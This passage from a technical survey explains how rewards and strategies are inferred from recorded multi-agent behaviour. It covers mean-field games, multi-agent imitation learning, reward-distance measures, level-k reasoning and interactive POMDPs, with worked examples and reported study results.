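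With thousands of agents, even one network per agent is too many. Mean-field games replace the other agents with the distribution of the whole population, such as the share of commuters on each road. In a mean-field equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to this distribution, and the distribution results from everyone following that policy. An observer then needs to learn only one reward, which depends on the state, an agent's own action and the distribution. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2022) infers this reward from individual behaviour, because methods that treat the population as a single decision-maker can't represent agents whose interests conflict. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021) applies adversarial training to the same kind of game. The simplification requires agents to be interchangeable,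 and what can be inferred still depends on how the other agents behaved in the data. If 60% of drivers take the highway every morning, the logit formula implies that the highway is worth $0.41\tau$ more than the back road at that level of traffic. To predict how many would take it after a toll, a planner also needs to know its value when it is emptier, but the data include no such mornings.

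## Errors from short recordings and unvisited states

Even in situations that the record covers, an observer can only estimate how the agents behave. If the two agents who each play A half the time both gain 2 by matching, then $d=e=2$. Over 625 rounds, the observed frequency of A is typically off by about 2 percentage points, so the observer may well conclude that the partner plays A 52% of the time. The agent's Nash condition is then $0.52\,d=0.48\,e$, which excludes the true reward. Yet against a partner who really played A 52% of the time, an agent with that reward could gain only 0.04 per round by always playing A instead of playing it half the time.

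An exact equilibrium condition can reject the true reward even when there is a lot of data. After 1,000 rounds, the chance that the partner has played A exactly 500 times is about 2.5%. Methods therefore allow approximate equilibria, keeping every reward under which no agent could gain more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. A tolerance of 0.04 readmits the true reward, but it also admits a reward under which A is better by 0.08 whatever the partner does. Any reward passes if it is divided by a large enough number, so the observer again has to fix the size of the rewards first.

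The tolerance can shrink as the record grows, roughly like $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ rounds. The amount of data needed depends on the game as well as the desired accuracy. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* shows that its method needs more samples when the equations for the reward weights are nearly redundant, because small errors in the frequencies then cause large errors in the weights.

### Sample sizes for the feasible set

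Freihaut and Ramponi calculated how many samples are enough to estimate the feasible reward set accurately. Their observer can use a simulator to draw a next state for any state and joint action. The observer samples every combination equally often, estimates the transition probabilities from the counts, and computes the feasible set for the estimated game.

They measure the error by exploitability, in two directions. For every truly feasible reward, the estimated set must contain a reward whose equilibrium play leaves no agent more than $\epsilon$ to gain under the true one. Every reward in the estimated set must also have such a partner in the true set. Without the second requirement, an observer could succeed by returning all possible rewards. For deterministic equilibria, the number of samples needed is at most of order

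$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S|\prod_i|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. With ten states, two agents with two actions each, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about 32 million, before any constants. The product in the numerator is the number of joint actions, which is 25 for two agents with five actions each and nearly 10 million for ten such agents. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that learning an equilibrium from scratch also has an exponential cost in the worst case.

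Part of this requirement comes from solving the game again. An observer who only wants to check whether recorded deterministic play is an equilibrium needs the transitions for the recorded joint action and for each joint action in which exactly one agent deviates from it. For the ten agents, that is 41 joint actions per state.

Nearly all the samples in the bound are used to learn the environment. The bound assumes deterministic play, where seeing each agent once in each state reveals its whole policy, so it doesn't apply to the agents who play A half the time. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound for logit play allows for errors in estimated frequencies.

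An accurate estimate of the feasible set also doesn't help the observer choose a reward from it. The criterion pairs each estimated reward with *some* feasible reward and measures exploitability under that feasible reward, which may be far from what the agents want. As the earlier examples showed, even the exact feasible set contains rewards that lead to badly exploitable play.

### Deviations missing from the record

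A simulator can start in any state, but recorded agents visit only the states their own play leads to. Their equilibrium may depend on what they would do in states they never visit. For example, a chess player known to have a strong answer to some gambit will rarely face that gambit. Someone who learns to imitate the player from recorded games won't learn the answer, and opponents can beat the imitator by playing the gambit.

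Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* for a mediator, such as a navigation app, that learns to recommend actions by copying an expert mediator. They compare two measures of success. The value gap is the most that any agent loses under the new recommendations if everyone obeys. The regret gap is how much more an agent could gain by disobeying the new recommendations than by disobeying the expert's. If nobody could gain by disobeying the expert, the regret gap is the exploitability of the new recommendations.

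For a single agent, the two gaps are equal, because the best achievable return is the same in both cases. For several agents, write $\pi^E$ for the expert's recommendations, $\pi^L$ for the learned ones and $\phi$ for a deviation by agent $i$. The agent's gain from deviating is

$$\big[V_i(\pi^L,\phi)-V_i(\pi^E,\phi)\big]+\big[V_i(\pi^E,\phi)-V_i(\pi^E)\big]+\big[V_i(\pi^E)-V_i(\pi^L)\big].$$

The last bracket is the loss when everyone obeys, which good imitation makes small. The middle bracket is the gain from disobeying the expert. The first bracket compares the learner and the expert after the deviation, possibly in states missing from the expert's record.

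In Tang and colleagues' counterexample, two agents share a reward and have three actions each. The expert tells both to play $a_1$ in the first state, which leads to a path that pays nothing. If agent 1 plays $a_2$ instead, they reach a state that never appears in the recordings. From there, they enter a path that pays 1 per step if agent 1 plays $a_2$ and agent 2 plays $a_1$. The expert would have told both to play $a_3$, so agent 1 couldn't reach the paying path alone. The learner has no data for this state and happens to tell both to play $a_1$, so agent 1 can reach that path by playing $a_2$ twice. In a game of $H$ steps, this deviation gains $H-2$, even though the learner copied everything the expert did. Both agents would benefit here, so high exploitability doesn't always mean that a deviation harms another agent.

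A simulator shows where a deviation leads but not what the expert would have recommended there, so practising in one doesn't solve the problem. Tang and colleagues' bound on the value gap grows with $H$ for inverse reinforcement learning with a simulator and with $H^2$ for behavioural cloning. The worst-case bound on the regret gap is the same for both methods.

"Multi-Agent Imitation Learning: Value is Easy, Regret is Hard" proposes two algorithms that control the regret gap, MALICE and BLADES. Both assume that a deviation in one step can change an agent's return by at most a fixed amount $u$ if play then continues as before, which rules out mistakes that even the expert can't recover from. MALICE also assumes that the expert visits every state with probability at least $\beta$. It gives extra weight to recorded states that a deviation would make more common. With an imitation error of $\varepsilon$,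 measured with these weights, the regret gap is of order $\varepsilon uH$. The bound for plain cloning is $1/\beta$ times as large, and $\beta$ can be tiny in a long game. BLADES doesn't need the expert to visit every state, but it has to simulate each possible deviation and ask the expert what to do in the states it leads to.

Both algorithms loop over all deviations. A deviation specifies an agent's response to each recommendation in each state, so even with ten states and two actions, one agent has about a million deviations.

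### Coverage, or an expert to ask

In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the game a record must cover. They focus on two-player zero-sum games in which the recorded players are at a Nash equilibrium. If one player switches to a different best response to the recorded opponent, some states may come up more often than in the record. They call the largest ratio of a state's frequency after the switch to its frequency in the record, over all states and best responses, the concentrability coefficient. A state that takes up 1% of the record but 50% of play after the switch has a ratio of 50.

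The coefficient is infinite if an alternative best response reaches a state that is missing from the record. Freihaut and colleagues prove that, for any method that learns from a fixed record, there is a game of this kind in which the learned policies have an exploitability of at least $1/(1-\gamma)$. This bound holds even with unlimited data and known transition probabilities.

A finite coefficient is not enough either. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with three states. Player 2 chooses between a state where both players get 0 and a state where they play a version of matching pennies, which is worth 1 to player 1 if player 1 plays it well. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins, and so always chooses the first state. The record therefore contains no examples of how player 1 plays matching pennies, and an imitator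 who plays it badly gives player 2 a reason to enter that state. As in the chess gambit, entering it would be a mistake against the original player, so a test limited to best responses to the original players leaves it out.

The record therefore has to cover every state that a best response to *any* policy could reach. Freihaut and colleagues write $C_{\max}$ for the corresponding ratio and prove that some games require on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Cloning needs at most order $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, so no method that uses a fixed record can improve on its $1/\varepsilon^2$ scaling. They also say that $C_{\max}$ is hard to calculate even for a simple grid, which makes it difficult to know in advance whether a record is good enough.

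The alternative is to query the experts in states they wouldn't normally visit. The two papers give three algorithms for this, none of which requires the recording to cover any particular states.

| Method | What it needs | Queries grow with | Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | Experts to query and a routine that computes best responses | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 16 |
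| MURMAIL | Experts to query | $1/\varepsilon^8$ | 256 |
| MAIL-WARM | Experts to query | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 |

MURMAIL repeatedly trains an opponent to seek out states where the imitator still differs from the expert, then asks the expert what to do there. Its bound contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^{12}$, which is a trillion when $\gamma=0.9$, so the bound is better evidence that the task is possible than that it is practical. A later method, MAIL-WARM, first learns how to reach each state while one expert follows the equilibrium policy. It then records the expert along these routes and clones the recorded behavior.

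Freihaut and colleagues tested the methods on a race across a three-by-three grid, in which the first player to reach the goal gets 1 and the other gets −1. Cloned policies remained exploitable no matter how much data they were trained on. Recording a mixture of equilibria covered more states and reduced the exploitability, but didn't eliminate it. With both MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM, exploitability fell as the number of queries rose, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries.

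Cloning errors do less harm in some games. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, consider agents whose recorded policies are best whatever the others do, like defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A partner's mistake then can't change an agent's best response. If cloning has an average error of $\varepsilon$ in the recorded states, the exploitability of $n$ such agents is at most $2n\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Bergerault et al. also show that recording only which states the agents visit isn't enough, even if the agents visit all of them. In their example, two agents visit each state exactly as often as the experts but take mismatched actions and lose heavily. This matters for data such as vehicle tracks, where an observer may see positions but not decisions.

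### What missing states mean for rewards

The methods in these papers learn policies without estimating rewards. But the impossibility results apply to every method that turns a fixed record into policies, including one that first infers rewards and then solves the game. Two games can produce the same record even if their rewards differ in the unvisited states.

In the three-state game, an observer who knows that the game is zero-sum can infer from player 2's choice to avoid the matching-pennies state that it is worth at least 0 to player 1. Otherwise, player 2 would go there. This gives a single inequality on the value of the whole subgame, which many different reward tables satisfy.

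One advantage of inferring a reward over cloning a policy is that the reward can carry over to new states if the observer knows something about its form. If matching pennies had appeared elsewhere in the record with the same stakes, the observer could assume those rewards apply in the unvisited state and work out how to play there.

Querying the agents would reveal their policies in the missing states and shrink the feasible set, but the ambiguities described in earlier sections would remain even if the policies were fully known. Querying also isn't always possible. For example, Zhang and colleagues used fixed recordings of animals.

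### Testing an inferred reward

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward and can compare it with the inferred one. Yu and colleagues did this with correlations, which are easy to compute but can change under potential shaping. For example, driver 1's shaped rewards of −5 for crossing and −0.6 for waiting have a correlation of −1 with the original rewards of 1 and 0, although both sets of rewards lead to the same behaviour.

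*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores such changes. The first step replaces each reward with a standard version,

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random states and actions. Adding a potential to $R$ leaves $C(R)$ unchanged, because the extra terms cancel. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive rescaling, and 1 for exact opposites. In a maze task with one agent, learned rewards that were closer to the true reward led to better policies, even in a maze that the agent hadn't trained in.

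The average in EPIC's first step includes moves that can't happen, such as a jump from one end of the maze to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward can be inaccurate for such moves because they are so unlike its training data, and proposes a distance that takes the environment's dynamics into account. *STARC* (2023) gives a general framework for comparing rewards, and describes EPIC as choosing one representative for all rewards that differ by shaping, then normalising its size.

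These distances treat a reward as belonging to a single agent, and they can mislead in games. The two altered prisoner's dilemmas from earlier show this when each is compared with the original, with all four joint actions weighted equally. Subtracting 4 whenever the other agent cooperates doesn't change how anyone plays, but it gives an EPIC distance of 0.66, close to the 0.71 of completely uncorrelated rewards. Lowering the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2 gives a distance of only 0.35, even though it makes mutual cooperation a false equilibrium. An observer who used EPIC to choose between these two rewards for predicting play would therefore choose the wrong one. A mediator deciding whether to offer a contract would have good reason to prefer the second, so the right distance depends on what the reward is for.

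Exploitability directly tests the consequences of using the inferred rewards. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) credits Waugh and colleagues with first making low exploitability the aim of imitation in one-shot games. But two stag hunters who both hunt hare have an exploitability of zero, even if the recorded hunters both caught stag and did much better. The test also doesn't evaluate the inferred reward if the agents learned their policies by copying the record, as they partly do in adversarial training, so agents should learn from the inferred reward alone. In a large game, the search for profitable deviations may also miss some.

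Testing an inferred reward with new partners can show that it merely reproduces old habits, as it did with Fu and colleagues' bidders. The test covers only the partners researchers try, so a reward that works against slightly weaker bidders may still fail against a cartel. For real drivers, firms or animals, nobody knows the true reward, so researchers can't compare the inferred reward with it or use it to measure exploitability. They can still change the partners or the rules and check whether the agents behave as the inferred reward predicts. If they don't, researchers can't tell from that alone whether the error was in the reward or in the assumption about how the agents respond to one another.

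## Agents with limited depth of reasoning

In an equilibrium, every agent correctly predicts how the others tend to behave. Drivers who have never met, or people playing an unfamiliar game for the first time, have little basis for such predictions. Level-k reasoning allows agents to be wrong about each other. A level-0 agent follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random, without working out what the others will do. A level-1 agent plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 agent to level 1, and so on. Each agent above level 0 assumes that all the others are exactly one level below it, whatever their actual levels.

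In the related cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004, an agent responds to a mixture of all the levels below its own. The proportions usually follow a Poisson distribution, so the average level is enough to determine them. Either model can also include logit noise.

These models make inference easier because there is no equilibrium to find. Once the observer has fixed level 0 and guessed the rewards, each agent's level-1 policy is the solution to a single-agent problem in which the other agents' behaviour is known. The level-1 policies define the problems for level 2. With two agents and two levels above 0, the observer solves four single-agent problems for each guess. With logit noise, each level also has exactly one policy, so the observer doesn't have to choose among equilibria. For the two agents who each gain 2 by matching, a level-k model in which level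 0 chooses at random predicts that they play A half the time at every level, so it can't explain a pair who have settled on A.

Under Nash equilibrium, each agent expects the others to act as they actually do, so the observer can estimate these expectations from the recorded behavior and infer one agent's reward without knowing anyone else's. A level-2 agent instead responds to what it imagines the other agent would do at level 1, which depends on the other agent's reward, so the observer has to infer all the rewards together.

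### Level and reward at the junction

Suppose two drivers reach a junction and each chooses once whether to go or wait. Going while the other waits earns 2, waiting earns 0, and if both go, each loses the same amount $c>0$. A level-0 driver goes half the time. A level-1 driver expects to face a level-0 driver, so going is worth $\tfrac12\cdot 2-\tfrac12 c=1-c/2$, and the level-1 driver goes if $c$ is below 2. A level-2 driver expects the other to follow this rule, and so waits if $c$ is below 2 and goes if $c$ is above 2.

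| Driver | $c$ below 2 | $c$ above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Goes | Waits |
| Level 2 | Waits | Goes |
| Level 3 | Goes | Waits |

A driver who goes may be level 1 and not much afraid of a collision, or level 2 and more afraid of one. An observer can't infer either $c$ or the level without knowing the other. Watching the same situation many times doesn't help, even if the drivers are noisy. With $\tau=0.5$, for example, a level-1 driver with $c=1$ goes 73% of the time, and so does a level-2 driver with $c\approx2.8$.

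If a collision would be worse for one driver than for the other, we cannot infer how bad it would be for a level-2 driver who chooses without noise from that driver's decision. They go because they expect the other driver to wait, in which case there is no collision and going earns them 2.

Changing the reward for going alone can separate the explanations. Suppose the cost $c$ is 3 and the reward rises from 2 to 4. A level-1 driver switches from waiting to going, while a level-2 driver switches from going to waiting. Both switch when the reward passes $c$, so the direction of the switch distinguishes level 1 from level 2 and the switching point reveals the cost. Levels 1 and 3 still can't be told apart, because both switch in the same direction at the same point.

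The inference also depends on which model of limited reasoning the observer chooses. In a cognitive hierarchy with an average level of 1, a level-2 driver thinks the other is equally likely to be level 0 or level 1. With the original reward of 2, this driver goes if $c$ is below 2/3 or between 2 and 6, instead of whenever $c$ is above 2.

### Estimating levels along with rewards

*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) infers rewards, reasoning levels and attitudes to risk from the same recordings. It models risk with cumulative prospect theory, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With the settings in the paper's experiments, a 10% chance of the better of two outcomes counts as about 20%, and a 90% chance as about 59%. Each extra unit of reward also matters less than the one before.

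The algorithm starts with a guess at the rewards and at how strongly the agents distort probabilities. For this guess, it computes each agent's noisy policy at every level, using prospect-theory values in place of ordinary averages. It then goes through each recording and updates its belief about each agent's level $k$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(k\mid \text{record up to } t)\;\propto\;\pi_i^{(k)}(a_i^t\mid s_t)\;P(k\mid \text{record up to } t-1),$$

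where $\pi_i^{(k)}$ is agent $i$'s policy at level $k$. All levels start out equally likely. Finally, the algorithm averages the probability of the recorded actions over these beliefs and adjusts the guess to make the actions more probable. Because a level-2 policy responds to a level-1 policy, the algorithm has to track how a change in the rewards affects each level in turn. It repeats the whole process until the guess settles.

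This search finds only a local optimum, which matters when different combinations of level and reward can explain the same behavior. Suppose the observer at the junction considers only levels 1 and 2. Seeing a driver go once raises the probability of level 1 from 50% to 64% if the current guess is $c=1$, but lowers it to about 25% if the guess is $c=3$. The search may therefore converge to the explanation closer to its starting point.

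Tian and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents that had to leave a small room by different doors without colliding. The task was to recover 25 navigation rewards for each agent from 100 recordings. The baseline was a maximum-entropy method that ignores attitudes to risk and treats each agent as if it knew the other's path in advance. The learned rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.87 and 0.89 for the two agents, compared with 0.62 and 0.46 for the baseline. The method also identified the agents' levels correctly in 86% and 92% of recordings.

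The simulated agents followed the model that the method assumes, including its level-0 rule, so these results show that the algorithm works but not that people behave this way. The baseline left out both risk sensitivity and levels of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped more. In the same room, risk sensitivity affects agents differently depending on their level of reasoning. A level-1 agent expects the other to yield, but under prospect theory it underweights this likely event and acts more cautiously. A level-2 agent overweights the small chance that the other will yield and acts more boldly. An observer who ignored risk sensitivity could mistake either change for a difference in rewards.

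*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) drops the risk model and applies the idea to real drivers. It fits the rewards to 30 recordings of forced merges and tests them on another 15. Each driver's reward is a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety. The method again alternates between inferring levels and improving the rewards, and assumes that a driver's level stays constant throughout a merge. One baseline treats every driver as level 1, and the second assumes that each driver responds to the other driver's actual path.

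| Model | Average distance from the real paths | Decisions to yield or not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred for each driver | 10.86 | 93% |
| Every driver at level 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Each driver knows the other's path | 24.02 | 60% |

The difference between 93% and 73% is about three of the 15 test merges, but the new method also did better on path distances. In one example where every driver was level 1, the two cars waited for each other until the merging car was running out of road.

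The choice of levels changed the inferred rewards even more than the predictions. The recordings implied that drivers already in the lane cared mainly about progress and comfort when levels were inferred, but mainly about safety and comfort when everyone was assumed to be at level 1. Tian and colleagues prefer their own result, with inferred levels, because it fits the intuition that drivers with the right of way leave safety to others. That may be true, but these drivers may instead care about safety and expect the merging car to give way. A level-k model can represent this expectation only if one of its levels includes it.

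The assumption of a constant level is also doubtful. Tian and colleagues noticed in the traffic data that drivers may briefly compete for an advantage at the start of a merge, which a constant level can't represent.

### How deeply people reason

Laboratory experiments can test these models more directly because the researchers set the payoffs. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten earlier experiments. They fitted each model to some of the games and tested its predictions on the rest.

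Nash equilibrium predicted people's choices poorly. In 82% of the games, at least one person chose an action that no Nash equilibrium uses. Even after Wright and Leyton-Brown allowed players to choose at random some of the time, random choice accounted for well over half of the fitted model's predictions. Logit equilibrium and level-k models without logit noise each did better on some of the experiments. Quantal level-k, which combines limited depth of reasoning with logit noise, was the best of the established models. A simpler cognitive hierarchy model with the same two ingredients and only two parameters did slightly better.

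The estimated depth of reasoning was low. In the quantal level-k model, about 32% of the players were level 0, 42% were level 1 and 26% were level 2. In the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, the average level was between 0.70 and 0.76, about half the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues had recommended. The estimated share of players at each level depends on how the model represents mistakes. In a level-k model with uniformly random mistakes, a mistake looks just like level-0 play, so the estimated share of level-0 players could be anywhere from 1% to 42%.

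For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 games with two actions per player. They scored models on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained on the same kind of data gets 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A model of level-1 players with logit noise and risk aversion scored 82%. When they fixed the level at 2 but let the amount of noise vary from game to game, the score rose to 96%. Letting the level vary as well added only one percentage point.

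For inferring rewards, how noise varies between games may matter more than its exact level. Zhu and colleagues found that people made noisier choices and took longer to decide in more complex games. An observer who applied a noise parameter from an easy game to a hard one would mistake people's confusion for less concern about the outcome.

Both studies examined people's first attempts at a game, and Zhu and colleagues gave their participants no feedback between games. Most drivers have merged thousands of times, so they may predict one another much better than these players did. Zhu and colleagues also modelled the share of people who chose each action, so the good fit of a level-1 or level-2 model doesn't show that each person has a stable level.

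### Language models

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fitted the same models to the choices of six older language models, including GPT-4o, in 15 two-player games. The average levels were between about 0.4 and 1.25, similar to the human estimates, but they changed a lot with the set-up. In the Poisson model, GPT-4o-mini's average level was 0.61. This fell to 0.05 when it could first discuss the game with another copy of itself, and rose to 1.15 when it could see the previous rounds. The rise may not reflect deeper reasoning, because an agent that can see its opponent's past choices can respond to them directly.

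In some games, an agent's action doesn't identify its level because different levels choose the same action. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two players who claim items from a shared pool and get nothing if their claims together exceed it. If level 0 claims 6 of 10 items, level 1 claims the remaining 4, and level 2 claims 6 again. They designed games in which every level up to 9 or 10 takes a different action. In one of them, five players sit in a ring and choose numbers from 1 to 20, and successive levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13.

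When given a description of how deeply their opponent reasoned, four newer models came within one level of the correct action in over 80% of trials in every game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got the individual steps right but often stopped one level short. The models did much worse when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 past actions. Even with fairly consistent opponents, their accuracy ranged from 80–90% in one game to under 3% in another.

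These tests measure how deeply a model can reason when the task requires it, which may differ from how deeply it reasons by default. An observer who inferred a model's rewards from games it played badly could easily mistake the model's wrong prediction about its opponent for an unusual preference.

### The choice of level 0

Every higher level builds on level 0, so a mistake in the level-0 model affects all the inferred rewards. If a level-0 driver goes with probability $q$ at the junction, a level-1 driver goes when $c$ is below $2(1-q)/q$. Seeing a level-1 driver go therefore implies that $c$ is below 8 if $q=0.2$, below 2 if $q=0.5$, and below 0.5 if $q=0.8$.

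The two methods of Tian and colleagues show how much the choice of level-0 model can matter. In the risk-sensitive method, a level-0 agent accommodates the other agent's next move, so a level-1 agent expects to be accommodated and acts aggressively. In the driving study, a level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects, so a level-1 driver expects no cooperation and tends to yield. Level-1 behaviour is therefore nearly opposite in the two papers, and comparing levels between them would be meaningless.

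Most researchers assume that level-0 players choose at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, replaced this assumption with a mixture of simple rules, such as choosing the action with the highest possible payoff, the best worst case or the fairest possible outcome. This improved the predictions of all three kinds of model they tried and made the differences between them smaller. One version left the estimated share of level-0 players at 37%, the same as with random choice, but a more detailed version raised it to 65%. Much of the behavior classified as strategic reasoning when level 0 is random can therefore be classified as following simple rules when level 0 is defined differently.

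Evidence on how level-0 players behave is mixed. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe one experiment in which people's rushed first choices were close to random. In another, researchers read messages between teammates and found that level-0 play was clearly not random, and that players who reasoned further predicted it fairly accurately.

*Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (Chui, Hartline and Wright, 2022) tested how these choices affect the inference of rewards from human play. Participants played 24 games with three actions each and saw only the total payoffs. Afterwards, the researchers split each payoff into units of an imaginary good, worth $v$ each, and a money payment. For example, a payoff of 50 could be 3 units worth 10 each plus a payment of 20. They then hid $v$ and used each model to estimate it from the participants' choices. The table gives the average error as a percentage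 of the true value.

| Model of the players | $v=5$ | $v=20$ | $v=80$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1,041% | 64% | 20% |
| Logit equilibrium | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Logit equilibrium, with some random players | 827% | 37% | 10% |
| Noisy cognitive hierarchy, random level 0 | 193% | 12% | 8% |
| Logit equilibrium, with some players using simple rules | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| Noisy cognitive hierarchy, level 0 using simple rules | 6% | 5% | 5% |
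| Simple rules only | 13% | 12% | 12% |

Replacing random level-0 players with players who use simple rules improved the estimates far more than switching from an equilibrium model to a hierarchy. A random player's choices contain no information about $v$, so a model that attributes many choices to such players discards evidence. A player who picks the action with the highest possible payoff reveals something about $v$ without thinking about the opponent. Strategic reasoning still mattered, since the model with only simple rules had about twice the error of the best model.

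The problem was much easier than inferring a driver's reward, because $v$ was the only unknown part of the payoffs and was the same for everyone. The known payments also fixed the scale of the rewards. When Chui and colleagues removed these payments, the estimates were off by as much as a factor of ten.

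## Agents that infer one another's goals

Level-k agents usually know one another's goals, though they may misjudge how deeply others reason. Most equilibrium methods also assume that agents know one another's goals. Agents that have not met before must infer these goals from behavior. In a theory-of-mind model, agents hold beliefs about one another's goals and update them as they play.

Suppose driver 1 has the original junction rewards of 1 for crossing and −10 for a collision, with a discount factor of 0.9. Driver 1 thinks driver 2 is equally likely to be patient, with a 1% chance of going each second, or hurried, with a 20% chance. At first, going is too risky for driver 1. Each second that driver 2 stays put multiplies the odds that driver 2 is hurried by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. After nine such seconds, the probability that driver 2 is hurried has fallen from 50% to 13%, and driver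 1's best choice is to go.

Driver 1's reward never changed and neither car moved, so a method that gives driver 1 a single policy for each state has to treat the variation in driver 1's actions over the ten seconds as noise. Driver 1 waited nine times and went once, so the logit formula would make waiting worth $2.2\tau$ more than going. But waiting was better for the first nine seconds and going was better in the tenth. To infer this, the observer has to reconstruct driver 1's reward and changing beliefs, neither of which is in the record.

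### From actions back to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, studied how people infer the goal of a single moving agent. In their model, the observer assumes that the agent plans almost rationally, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\;P(\text{goal}).$$

The logit rule gives the probability of the actions from their long-run values. The result is a probability for every goal on a list, whereas most of the methods described so far give one best-fitting reward.

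Suppose a walker is equally likely to be heading for A or B, each step costs 1, and $\tau=1$. A wall with a gap stands in the way. A is ten steps away by either route, while B is ten steps away through the gap and twelve around the wall. The walker goes around the wall, which has a probability of 50% if the goal is A and 12% if it is B, so the probability that the goal is A rises from 50% to 81%. Past the wall, the walker turns towards B. Compared with turning the other way, this makes the remaining route two steps shorter if the goal is B and two steps longer if it is A, so the probability of A falls to 36%.

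The final probability of A depends on whether goals can change. It is 27% if the walker has a 25% chance of choosing its goal again after the first move. If the walker always chooses again, only the last move matters, and the probability is 12%.

Baker and colleagues compared such variants with human judgements. Participants watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each was to be the dot's goal. In one experiment, 16 people judged the dot's current goal partway along its path. In another, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. The table gives each model's correlation with the average ratings.

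| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last-move rule did almost as well as the best model, because most paths pointed clearly at one goal. It failed where the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier route was not. When the dot had gone around a wall with a gap in it, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, while the last-move rule gave them about equal probability. These correlations are evidence about how people infer goals, but they don't show that the inferences are correct, because the dots had no goals beyond the paths that Baker and colleagues designed.

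### Beliefs about beliefs

The dot in the maze wasn't watching anyone, but at the junction driver 2 may be watching driver 1 too. Driver 2 may take a long wait as a sign that driver 1 is timid. If driver 1 foresees this, driver 1 may edge forward to seem less timid.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) presents the interactive POMDP, a model for agents that infer one another's goals. In an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single agent can't see the state directly and plans using its beliefs about it. In the interactive version, the agent also has beliefs about the other agent, including that agent's reward and beliefs.

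A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats others as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 model describes the other agent, a level-2 agent considers level-1 models as well, and so on. This resembles level-k reasoning, except that the agent is unsure which model is right and revises its beliefs after each move by comparing what it observed with the actions each model predicts. It must also work out what the other agent would have seen under each model and how that would have changed the other agent's beliefs.

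In one example, two agents play a game with a tiger behind one door and a prize behind another. An agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which locates the tiger's growl correctly 85% of the time. An agent with one move left should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. After hearing two growls from the left, it is 97% sure. But whenever either agent opens a door, the game again places the tiger behind a random door. If the other agent opened a door between the two growls, the first growl is no longer informative, and the listener is only 85% sure. The listener gets some evidence of whether this happened from the creaking of doors and from considering what the other agent has probably heard.

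If an agent considers $M$ models at each level, solving each one requires solving $M$ models from the level below. An agent at level $l$ therefore has to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Even one POMDP can be very hard to solve. An observer inferring rewards may have to repeat the whole computation for each candidate reward function.

Researchers have looked for versions that require less computation. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent's behavior with a simpler nested model in which every agent sees the state, so the computation for that nested part grows only linearly with depth. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) notes that inference and planning each require the other, since an agent must simulate how its own actions will change the other's beliefs. It trains neural networks to approximate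 the inference.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi avoid the problem of multiple equilibria by having each agent play a best response to its beliefs. However, their model needs starting beliefs for every agent at every level, and different starting beliefs can lead to different play. An observer therefore has to guess the agents' starting beliefs instead of which equilibrium they are in.

### Helping, hindering and taking sides

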